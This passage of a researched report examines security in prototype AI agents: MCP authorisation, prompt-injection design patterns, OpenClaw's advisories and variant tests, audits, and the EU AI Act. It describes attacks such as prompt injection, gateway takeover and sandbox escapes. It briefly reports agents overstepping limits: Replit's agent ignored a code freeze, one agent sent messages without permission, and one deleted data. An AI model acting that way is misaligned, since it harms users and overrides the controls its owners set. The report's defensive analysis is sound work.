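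Developers took time to catch up, and in January 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June version as more widely implemented than the November one. The revision of 28 July 2026 required further work because it broke compatibility with older software. It made six changes to authorisation, including requirements that agents' connecting software check which login service sent a response and register again if a server moves to a different login service. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement also promises at least 12 months between declaring a feature outdated and removing it. This gives teams time to adapt but also lets old designs stay in use longer.

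Even a team that followed the official advice in spring 2025 may now have to retrofit its system. The March rules strongly recommended dynamic client registration, which lets any agent program register with a login service automatically. By November 2025 this was mainly a fallback. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that the July 2026 version discourages it in favour of another method. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of 2,428 servers with OAuth, or 46 per cent, offered dynamic client registration.

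The July revision could also lead developers to repeat an old mistake. To replace the protocol's built-in sessions, the project suggests that a server give the model an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back in later calls. A server that does not check each time that the basket belongs to the caller has the same fault that Brandel exploited at a Y Combinator startup.

Authorisation was still optional in September 2026, according to WorkOS. This is defensible, since a public weather service doesn't need to identify its users, but developers can also leave authorisation out by mistake.

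### Measurements of servers without it

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Of these, 40.55 per cent allowed use of their tools without authentication, 29 per cent relied on a fixed key or token, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55 per cent figure does not measure how many servers put people at risk.

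One of the open servers was meant for internal use, but anyone who could connect to it could search more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses. A developer who assumes that only colleagues will reach a server has little reason to add a login.

Adding OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server is secure either. The researchers tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The result doesn't apply to all servers with OAuth, because the researchers tested only those with automatic registration and had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls. The servers they left out were probably better protected than those they tested.

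In a later study, *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and reports that 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70 per cent, which includes servers with fixed keys because they also lack OAuth. Padilla searched in other places, including sites where developers share their projects, so the difference doesn't show that security got worse. Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the servers' owners, one of which let outsiders send their own commands to a database.

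Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6 per cent had disappeared three days later. Padilla calls the servers "production" deployments, though a server can answer requests correctly without anybody relying on it. Padilla interprets the turnover as a sign of rapid releases without security review, but it could equally mean that people switched off their demos, which would be good news.

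Neither figure measures how much of the problem arose because MCP had no authorisation rules until March 2025. Some open servers may be older than the rules, and their developers never updated them. Others may be newer, built by people who could have used the rules but didn't. Better defaults would help only with the newer servers. Researchers could separate the two groups by recording when each server first appeared and which version of the protocol it uses.

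### Designs that limit prompt injection

A team can also choose a design in which a successful injection has little effect. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The designs limit what the agent can do because the researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees.

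| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger an action on the list | Requests the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email | Plans that depend on what the data contains |
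| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document wrongly sorted | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Tamper with the text that the second model produces | Decisions by the main model based on the text itself |
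| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then processes the data | Change the content that the program handles | Changes of plan that the program didn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, before the removal | Details of the request that would have improved the answer |

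The dual-model design needs a third part made of ordinary code. Suppose the agent has to find an address in an email and send something to it. The model without tools finds the address, and the code stores it under a label. The model with tools then has the code send the message to the address stored under that label. This model never reads the address itself, so instructions hidden in that text can't affect it. Instructions hidden in the email could still make the first model return an attacker's address, and the code would send the message there.

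How much usefulness an agent loses by planning first depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an assistant that handles its owner's email and calendar, because the owner's request usually determines the steps. They expect a greater loss for an agent that answers questions from a database, because if the model can't see the results of its query, it can't judge whether they answer the question and try again. These are the researchers' judgements from ten design exercises, and they didn't build the agents and count how many tasks each version failed.

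The support agent is hard to secure because the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. Planning first doesn't help if the attacker wrote the request that the plan follows. Per-customer authorisation is therefore still the most important control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend something similar for a furniture shop's chatbot that can cancel orders and file returns. They suggest having customers log in, or restricting the model to one customer's data for the whole session, so that it can't access or change anyone else's orders.

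The startup could also add an action selector that limits the agent to, say, ten permitted actions, such as sending an order's status or proposing a refund for a person to approve. If these cover 800 of the 1,000 emails that arrive each month, employees have to answer the other 200. A team that starts with this design can add actions as it learns what customers ask for, and check each one before release. If it starts with an agent that tries to handle every email, it will have to tell customers that the agent no longer does some things they expect when it switches to the safer design.

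## What happened when the prototype OpenClaw spread to a mass of users?

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, began as a weekend project and gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars in about two months. During 2026 its maintainers tightened several unsafe defaults, but they kept its basic assumption that everyone who can instruct an agent is equally trusted. So organisations that wanted many people to use it safely had to build their own separation between users. OpenClaw is probably the best-documented case of a prototype that became popular before its security was settled, because its code, release notes and security reports are public.

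### From weekend script to foundation

Peter Steinberger, a programmer in Austria, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. The earliest entry in Clawdbot's *Changelog* dates from 25 November. OpenClaw's January announcement describes the first version as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". According to OpenClaw's later post about its foundation, Steinberger was annoyed that no such tool existed and "prompted it into existence", so an AI wrote much of the code.

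The project was first called Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, and its changelog records a switch from Clawdis to Clawdbot in early January 2026. It became Moltbot later that month after Anthropic's lawyers objected, and then OpenClaw. Sources date the last change to 29 or 30 January. Both dates are defensible, because OpenClaw's release feed stamps version 2026.1.29 at 6:24 a.m. Central European Time on 30 January, when it was still the 29th in California. *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (mjtsai, 2026) dates the announcement to the 30th.

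By then the project had over 100,000 stars, and its site had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. Moltbook, the social network for agents, became popular at about the same time. By April the star count had reached 363,000, though stars measure interest rather than use. The foundation later reported 4.5 million new agents a week, but it doesn't say how it counts them or how many people still use theirs a week later.

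On 15 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and that a foundation would take over OpenClaw with OpenAI's continued support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. In a post about the move on his own site, steipete, Steinberger still called OpenClaw a "playground project". The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and OpenAI is his employer and a major donor to the foundation. The foundation calls itself independent, and OpenClaw's open licence partly supports this claim because anyone may copy the code and continue the project without the foundation.

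### One gateway and one trusted user

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's own computer or on a rented server. In *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*, ppaolo traces a WhatsApp message through the system. An adapter converts the message into a common format. The gateway checks whether the sender is approved and finds the conversation, or session, it belongs to. The agent program then adds earlier messages and stored notes and starts the usual loop in which the model calls tools, including shell commands and a browser. The answer goes back through WhatsApp.

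A text from a phone can make OpenClaw act on a computer that holds the owner's files and passwords. Users can extend the agent with skills, which are folders of written instructions. Strangers publish many of these on ClawHub, the project's marketplace.

OpenClaw's security documentation assumes one trusted operator per gateway. If several people can message an agent that has tools, each of them can use all of its permissions. Separate sessions keep their conversations apart but don't limit what each person can make the agent do. This is easy to misunderstand, and even ppaolo, who read the code closely, called sessions "security boundaries". An owner can set stricter rules for group chats, but the documentation describes session identifiers as routing labels that grant no permissions.

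By default, the agent runs commands on the host computer without asking for approval. The documentation describes this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The choice has some justification, since people refused so few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment that constant approval requests might have added little protection. But this argument works best if only the owner can influence the agent, and an agent that reads email and web pages also takes in text from strangers. The documentation also advises users to start with the smallest access that works, but the default gives the agent more than that.

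Until the evening of 30 January, when the project already had 100,000 stars, OpenClaw's security policy had no section on which reports the maintainers would not treat as vulnerabilities. The design had already assumed a single user, but newcomers were less likely to find this out before the section was added.

### Was it open to the network by default?

The project's own records contradict accounts suggesting that early versions of OpenClaw were open to anyone on the internet, though they confirm a different security gap. One such account, the United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw*, refers to 135,000 exposed installations and states that OpenClaw "has no authentication".

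By default, the gateway accepted connections only from the same computer. Clawdbot's README, which predates the project's last two name changes, already shows this setting, and an advisory in GitLab's database confirms it for versions up to 2026.2.9. The evidence doesn't cover the project's first weeks. The gateway could also require a password or token. UNU's statement is fair only in that OpenClaw has no separate accounts for different users.

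Users could still expose a gateway without meaning to. People who ran OpenClaw in Docker, a common container system, found that the local-only setting made the gateway unreachable from outside the container. *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* records two official workarounds, both of which widen network access. Others put the gateway behind a proxy, a program that forwards outside traffic. The forwarded requests then seemed to come from the same computer, and according to GitLab, one chat connection accepted them without a password until version 2026.2.12. NVD's *CVE-2026-28395* describes an exception to local-only access, but it affected an optional browser extension under one setting.

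Chat apps were the main way for strangers to reach an agent. Until 8 January 2026, an agent could be open to messages from anyone if its owner hadn't listed approved senders, especially on Telegram, where strangers can find bots by searching. *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.1.8* (2026), the release notes for that day, told users to update as soon as possible. From then on, unknown senders needed the owner's approval. The fix came about three weeks before the project passed 100,000 stars, so most users probably never had the open setting.

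In late January, researchers at the company DepthFirst found that a malicious website could take control of a user's gateway, even if the gateway was local-only. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw shortly before it became public on 3 February.

### What the 470 advisories have in common

A security advisory describes a flaw and, usually, its fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first 73, and 247 more came in March and the first half of April.

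| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 26% |
| Incoming messages from chat apps | 119 | 25% |
| Rules about which commands may run | 77 | 16% |
| Tool calls, such as file and browser actions | 69 | 15% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8% |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | 6% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2% |
| Other | 6 | 1% |

Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection takes place. This doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because OpenClaw usually closes reports of it without an advisory unless they also demonstrate a way around some other control.

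Suwansathit and colleagues blame a "closed-world assumption". The developers wrote each part of the system as if its inputs came from a limited set of cooperative sources, and then people connected it to the open internet. The clearest example is that several chat connections recognised approved senders by a display name or username, which people can change, instead of a permanent account number. Thirteen advisories describe this mistake, which recurred because each connection had its own code for identifying senders. The researchers argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13.

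An automated test had confirmed that owners could approve Telegram contacts by username. The maintainers removed that feature and reversed the test, which now checks that messages from senders approved only by username are blocked. They also had to write a repair tool to convert the usernames in existing settings into account numbers, because the fix would otherwise have locked out contacts whom owners had approved.

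Similarly, OpenClaw's sandbox relied on Docker's normal protections but did not block a setting that switched them off. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six.

A second problem is that each part of the system applied its own rules about whom to trust. In one case, three flaws that reviewers had rated moderate or high together allowed full control of the host computer. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore recommend a single policy check covering the whole path from the model's request to the command. Their close analysis relies mostly on a February snapshot of 190 advisories, so their diagnosis is better supported for early flaws than for later ones.

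### The maintainers' reply

Steinberger responds that most reports describe the product working as intended. According to OpenClaw's post on the subject, there were 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746, or 57 per cent, as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they closed 95. Typical invalid reports described the agent running commands or plugins executing code.

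These figures don't undermine the advisory study. In a talk that spring, summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger put the number of published advisories at roughly 469, almost exactly the study's total of 470, so the study probably counted reports that the maintainers had accepted. Which reports count as invalid also depends on the trust model. OpenClaw treats it as expected behaviour if one person on a shared gateway can read another's conversations, but a company that gave both people access might call it a breach.

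Steinberger also objects to "Agents of Chaos", a study in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He is right that the administrator rights were not a default. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, commands run without approval unless the user changes the setting, and Steinberger tells groups in his post to "turn on sandboxing", so the sandbox isn't on by default either.

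The post does acknowledge real bugs. The maintainers fixed faults in authentication, the sandbox and the approval process, and stopped reconnecting devices from gaining wider permissions. Some fixes removed features or broke setups that had been safe for a single user. The project also moved functions out of its core into optional plugins, so a typical installation contains less code to attack. Steinberger used to make every release alone, but a second person now takes part.

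OpenClaw shipped 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, before pausing for nearly seven weeks to prepare version 2.0. Frequent releases deliver fixes quickly but leave the maintainers little time to find out what a fix has broken.

### What became a default and what stayed optional

| Control | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway accepts only local connections | Original default, as far as records show | By January 2026 |
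| Unknown senders need the owner's approval | Retrofitted as a default | January 2026 |
| Warning when several people seem to share an agent | Retrofitted in a security audit that users run themselves | February 2026 |
| Installation of a plugin stops if its code scan fails | Retrofitted as a default, with an override | March 2026 |
| Model cannot change most of the gateway's settings | Retrofitted as a default | By May 2026 |
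| Approval for devices that pair with a setup code | Retrofitted | May 2026 |
| No network installation without authentication | Retrofitted as a default | August 2026 |
| Approval before commands run on the host | Optional | – |
| Sandbox | Optional | – |
| Separation between users who don't trust each other | Needs separate gateways or an added layer | – |

The February, March and later May entries come from the release notes *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.24-beta.1* (2026), *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1* (2026) and *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.5* (2026).

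Most of the new defaults control who or what gets access. The sandbox and command approval, which limit the agent once it is running, stayed optional. This is likely because keeping strangers out rarely inconveniences the agent's owner, whereas asking them to approve every command would interrupt them all day.

OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the model "is not a trusted principal", so the gateway now blocks most changes the model tries to make to its configuration. But by default the model can also run commands on the computer where that configuration is stored, so the restriction is much stronger if the owner also turns on the sandbox.

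ClawHub now checks skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, according to OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, including around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

Version 2.0 added shared sessions, which let several people work with one agent. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that owners can decide who may read, suggest changes or take part, but the developers say these settings are not a security boundary. OpenClaw has become a tool for teams, but its trust model still treats everyone on a gateway as one trusted party. This may suit a small team whose members already share passwords, but not a company that has to keep personnel files from most of its staff.

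### Layers that others built

UNU separated users from one another without changing OpenClaw's code. People sign in to its platform with an existing account, such as one from Google, Microsoft or their employer, and each gets a workspace with separate computing power, storage and keys. The platform writes OpenClaw's settings for each user and restores them if anyone alters them. OpenClaw runs without administrator rights on a read-only system and can connect only to approved outside services. To adopt a new version of OpenClaw, the university changes one version number.

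Workspaces shut down after 30 minutes without use. UNU puts the cost at under $450 a month for 300 to 400 registered users, or less than $1.50 each. This excludes the work of building the platform, but it suggests that running costs are no reason to put everyone on one gateway.

UNU runs 93 automated tests to check that one user's data cannot leak into another's workspace. The university wrote the tests itself, however, and reports no attack by outsiders. It states that the platform is meant for employees on trusted infrastructure, and that it would need stronger isolation to serve strangers on the public internet.

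UNU is too optimistic in claiming that the worst an agent can do is produce bad files, which the user can delete. That holds for an empty workspace, but users can also connect Slack, Telegram and GitHub, where a misled agent could send messages or change code. Separate workspaces protect users from one another but don't protect a user's outside accounts from that user's own agent.

The university suggests using the platform for hackathons, with 200 workspaces for a weekend. Every team would then have isolation that few would build for themselves, at least while their agents stayed on the platform.

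NVIDIA took a similar approach with NemoClaw. One command installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's open models and OpenShell, a secure runtime that confines the agent. The foundation reports that Siemens and other industrial companies are building engineering agents on it. In the spring talk, Steinberger said he had tested NemoClaw with OpenAI's security tool, which quickly found several ways out of its boundary. Steinberger works for OpenAI, but he had no obvious reason to embarrass NVIDIA's engineers, who were also helping to secure OpenClaw. The finding applies to an early version and doesn't show how secure NemoClaw is now, but it does show that an added layer needs as much testing as the software inside it.

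### Five products based on OpenClaw

Companies also turned OpenClaw into their own products. In April 2026, Wang, Gao and colleagues at Xidian University and the telecommunications company China Unicom tested OpenClaw and five of these products for *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026). They used 205 test cases in 13 categories, from gathering information about a target to disrupting a business.

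| Product | Company | Form | One notable weakness (share of attacks that succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini | OpenClaw | User's own machine | Gathering information, 71% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | Desktop application | Gaining higher privileges, 70% |
| QClaw | Tencent | Local assistant, controlled through WeChat | Obtaining credentials, 86% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Mainly a cloud service | Spreading to other machines, 67% |
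| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Cloud service | Gathering information, 50% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Cloud service | Running malicious commands, 58% |

The table doesn't rank the products, because they used different models and their weaknesses come from different categories. Some categories were also small. Results such as 85.71 and 14.29 per cent are sevenths, so those categories may have had only seven or 14 tests. And gathering information often involves ordinary commands that an administrator might need, so a product that refused them all would be less useful.

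With the same model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded in 8 per cent of tests on OpenClaw and 67 per cent on KimiClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the software around the model, including how it combines tools and how long it continues a task. KimiClaw had an extra control, a list of forbidden words that blocked some messages before they reached the agent, but this evidently did not make up for the agent's wider abilities.

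OpenClaw's safety also depends on the model it runs on. No attempts to steal data succeeded when it ran on GPT-5.4-Mini, compared with 20 per cent on Kimi K2.5. A company that adopts OpenClaw can therefore make it safer or more dangerous without changing its core design, so tests of the original are a poor guide to the safety of a particular product.

### What users report

Advisories describe flaws in code, but many problems come from how people set up and use an agent. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for these problems in more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 security-tagged GitHub issues. After manual review, they kept 162 posts and 180 issues and matched them to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

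They found 521 instances of a weakness. Access problems, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, made up 35 per cent, followed by exposure of sensitive data (18 per cent) and injection (17 per cent). Network problems made up only 4 per cent, despite the attention that exposed gateways had received. One user reported that an agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours. Another had connected an agent to Discord and Telegram and complained that it sent messages without permission.

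The flaws described in these reports are unconfirmed, and some users may have misunderstood a setting or repeated a story they had read. Like the public incidents at startups, the reports don't show how often harm occurs.

The replies on Reddit contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. Limiting the agent's access was the most common (27 per cent), ahead of isolating it (17 per cent) and requiring human approval (10 per cent). These users mostly recommended controls that work when nobody is watching, though people who answer security questions on Reddit probably know more about security than the average owner.

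### Why OpenClaw is not a typical prototype

Few prototypes attract this much scrutiny, and AI tools made reports easy to produce. A high number of advisories therefore reflects attention as well as bad code, and an obscure agent with the same faults might have none.

OpenClaw also received far more help than most projects can expect. NVIDIA contributed engineers, Tencent provided full-time maintainers, and OpenAI supplied a tool that searches for security flaws. Steinberger had already spent 13 years building a company. A three-person startup that discovered the same problems would have to fix them while looking for customers, and might well take longer or give up.

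OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so trusting a single user was a sensible starting point, but a startup that serves many customers from one system can't assume a single trusted user even in its first week. OpenClaw is also worth studying largely because it became popular, and studying it leaves out similar weekend projects that never found users, including any whose developers chose safer defaults from the start.

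## What gets controls into a prototype early, and what do they cost?

Safe defaults seem to be the best way to get controls into a prototype early, because a team gets them without spending time on them or knowing it needs them. The evidence is modest, and much of it comes from companies that sell the tools. Other influences are weaker or come later. No hackathon organiser seems to have measured whether security rules change what teams build, audits rarely happen before a product has customers, and European law largely doesn't regulate development until it involves real people.

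### Defaults in coding agents and app builders

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 had an approval step, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. These counts include features whether or not they are on by default. Defaults can differ widely between products. The coding agent Aider has no sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex runs in a container cut off from the network.

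Many of the written rules are also weak. In Claude Code and Cursor, they are often text files that the model reads but can ignore, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. Teams can't simply rely on a model to write enforceable rules either. In AgentSpec, a system built to do this, the model produced only about 71 per cent of the rules needed.

The table lists some dated changes to products that small teams use.

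| Date | Change | Effect the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lovable scans its customers' apps for missing database rules | None |
| July 2025 | Replit starts separating development databases from production ones | None |
| October 2025 | Claude Code gets a sandbox for commands | 84% fewer permission requests in Anthropic's own use |
| By December 2025 | Lovable makes projects private by default | None |
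| Spring 2026 | Railway delays deletions requested by programs for 48 hours | None |
| August 2026 | Claude Code's auto mode becomes the default on most plans for individuals and small teams | Nine times longer between interruptions |

Both measured effects concern convenience, and both come from Anthropic. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports the 84 per cent cut in permission requests, which would reduce 50 requests in a session to eight. The sandbox restricts which folders a command can change and which websites it can contact, so commands that stay within those limits can run without asking. Having fewer requests might also make people read the remaining ones more carefully, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. Nobody seems to have tested this. At launch, the sandbox was off by default and users had to switch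 it on.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while file tools and any connected MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. Developers can instead run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, but an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read. A sandbox with a list of permitted websites would have prevented the PocketOS deletion only if Railway had not been on the list, and a developer who uses Railway every day would probably have included it.

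The best independent evidence for safe defaults is a small experiment by Ong and Vikati, in which the security of an AI-written web app depended mostly on its framework. Choosing a safe framework adds almost no work to a new project, whereas one of the stronger security instructions in the SusVibes experiments led the agent to produce fewer working solutions.

Defaults also have drawbacks. Wang, Li and Tian describe closed defaults, such as Codex's, as safe but obstructive, because a developer whose agent can't download a package has to stop and grant access. They also point out that each click on "always allow" widens the agent's permissions and that nothing narrows them again. An agent that starts with strict defaults can therefore have loose permissions by the end of a busy weekend.

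### What hackathon organisers could require

Organisers can give every team an isolated workspace, supply made-up data, ask for a short description of what could go wrong, or award points for security, as some already do in some form. None of the organisers discussed earlier has published a comparison of projects built with and without these measures, so the case for all four rests on expert judgement.

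Two contests give indirect evidence about scoring. The Warsaw judges used security scan results, but most teams still left out guardrails because these made their agents less accurate. It isn't clear whether the teams knew about the scan in advance. Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did know the rules, and Team Atlanta held back risky patches to avoid the accuracy penalty, although Theori submitted some. So scores can change behaviour, at least when teams know about them and the points matter. Choosing what to score is difficult, since the Warsaw scan didn't count controls such as a read-only database login.

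A better test for a short event might use made-up records for two customers, supplied by the organisers. A judge logs in as one customer and asks the agent for the other's data. The test takes about a minute, works on any agent that handles personal records, and would catch the fault that Brandel exploited at a Y Combinator startup.

Organisers could base the description of risks on four questions from Sprague, a commentator quoted by IT Brief UK: what may the agent access, what is out of bounds, who gets an alert when it approaches a boundary, and who is responsible if it crosses one? Sprague wrote them for companies, but a hackathon team could answer them in half an hour. The answers wouldn't protect anyone by themselves, though a team that can't say what its agent may access has probably given it too much access.

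Isolated workspaces can be inexpensive, judging by the United Nations University's platform, but its users are mostly idle, so a busy hackathon weekend would cost more per person. The larger drawback is that a team loses the isolation when it moves its agent to an ordinary server after the event.

### What an audit examines

A startup that sells to large companies soon meets their security reviewers, who often ask for a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's opinion on the startup's security controls. The simpler version covers how the controls are designed on a given date, and the fuller one tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Chio, who runs the vendor-checking company Coverbase, calls the report the "de facto signal of trust" in business software. Reviewers also commonly ask for ISO 27001, which certifies how a company manages information security.

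The auditor starts from the company's description of its system and controls, then collects evidence that the controls operate. For example, the auditor may pick some former employees and check that the company closed their accounts, or pick some code changes and check that a second person approved them. A startup that does this work properly is less likely to have an old administrator password in circulation.

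But the auditor doesn't have to attack the agent. If the company hasn't listed a control against prompt injection, the audit may not cover it at all. An agent could pass one customer's messages to another while every control in the report worked as described. Fini, which sells customer-service agents, argues in its glossary that buyers can learn little about an agent's behaviour from company-level documents. The argument is sound, though Fini benefits if buyers want agent-specific certificates.

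Audits also come late. A three-day-old prototype doesn't have months of records to examine, and a startup has little reason to pay for an audit before a customer asks for one. The prospect of an audit can still influence early choices if the founders know what reviewers will want. Security policies kept some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed from using certain code libraries, so outside rules can affect a design, though they don't necessarily make it safer.

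### The allegations against Delve

An audit only helps if it is done honestly. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of selling certificates that weren't backed by real compliance. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the two main claims: that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and that it sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing.

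In *Delve*, the accuser, deepdelver, published what the post calls a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports, and alleged that Delve hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures its customers had never put in place. According to Infinity Compliance, a compliance publication, the allegations also included that many of Delve's advertised connections to customers' systems were manual uploads, such as screenshots. Such uploads can't show whether a control is still working a week later.

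Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations, called the material "falsified" and "AI-generated", and said no sensitive data had been exposed. On 4 April the company said that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier. Delve had been in Y Combinator's winter 2024 batch. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar has since confirmed that the company and the accelerator have parted ways, and Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory.

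These are allegations, not findings by a court or a regulator. Delve's split from Y Combinator doesn't settle them, since an accelerator might drop a company over the publicity alone. Some details are disputed. The accuser wrote that Delve used Lovable's name to reassure doubtful clients. Lovable responded that it is not a Delve customer, which leaves open whether it used to be one.

Even without a verdict, the affair is a warning against relying on the certificate alone. IANS notes that companies may be liable if the certificates they relied on turn out to be flawed. A buyer can reduce the risk with little effort by asking for two test accounts and trying to read one account's data from the other. This checks whether customers' data is kept separate more directly than most SOC 2 reports would.

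### Agent standards and insurers

AIUC-1 is an attempt at a standard for the agent itself, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality site, cautions that it is a commercial initiative of one small company, AIUC. Larger organisations have since taken it up. The standards body BSI sells a certification that, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, combines attacks on the agent with a structured audit. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its registry, and says the process includes quarterly red teaming.

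For an agent, this is better than a company-level audit alone because someone attacks the product itself. Zeltser, who writes about security certifications, notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, and that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a startup to get certified is that buyers ask for it.

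AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from the firm Schellman discuss the tests in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode whose summary mentions thousands of simulated attacks. If an agent resists 3,000 attacks drawn at random from a large collection, the true success rate for such attacks is probably below 0.1 per cent. But even at 0.1 per cent, an attacker who can try 1,000 of them has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Attackers can also invent methods that the collection doesn't contain. Passing is therefore good evidence that an agent withstands common attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

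The same episode supports the case for insurance, which AIUC arranges through Lloyd's of London. The company under audit pays its auditor, who may lose business by being strict. An insurer has a reason to want honest tests because it loses money if it covers an unsafe agent. The argument is sensible, and that incentive might have mattered in a case like the one alleged against Delve, but there seem to be no public figures on claims or on whether certified agents have fewer incidents than others. An insurer may also find it easier to limit what it pays for than to study each agent closely.

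### How the EU AI Act treats a prototype

The European Union's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with unfinished AI products. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system is "placed on the market or put into service", and a recital explains that this is to avoid undermining research and development. A hackathon agent that runs on sample data in front of judges is therefore outside the Act, regardless of how well it is built. Other EU law still applies, so a team that loads real patients' records into its demo has to follow data protection law from the start.

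The exemption can end earlier than founders expect. A team places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU, even for free. Putting a system into service includes supplying it to a first customer and starting to use it oneself. A startup that uses its own agent to process its own invoices may therefore have put it into service without any outside users. Systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes are exempt at every stage, but a company in a defence accelerator that sells the same agent to hospitals gets no exemption for that version. Free and open-source systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's prohibitions, or have transparency duties.

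Testing in real-world conditions affects people outside the team, and the EU AI Act excludes it from the development exemption. The Act's *Article 60a* uses the legal definition, which covers temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulation that check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test doesn't count as a release as long as it follows the Act's conditions.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets those conditions for high-risk systems. Suppose a startup wants to try an agent that ranks job applicants, one of the uses the Act treats as high-risk, at two employers. It must:

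- submit a test plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to respond, after which silence counts as approval unless national law rules this out;
- register the test and have a base or a legal representative in the EU;
- get informed consent from the applicants, who may withdraw at any time;
- have qualified people oversee the test, and make sure the employers can reverse or ignore the agent's rankings;
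- finish within six months, with one possible extension of another six;
- report serious incidents and accept liability for any damage.

Several of these conditions are good engineering for any pilot. If people can reverse the agent's decisions and somebody competent is watching, an error is much less likely to do lasting harm. But the conditions don't cover prompt injection or authorisation, so a startup could meet all of them with an agent that shows one applicant another's CV.

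Most startup agents are not high-risk. A shopping assistant, for example, doesn't need an approved test plan. Once real customers use it, the team can no longer rely on the development exemption, and the team's main duty under the Act is then usually to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

### Dates as they now stand

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of the AI Act. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

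| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
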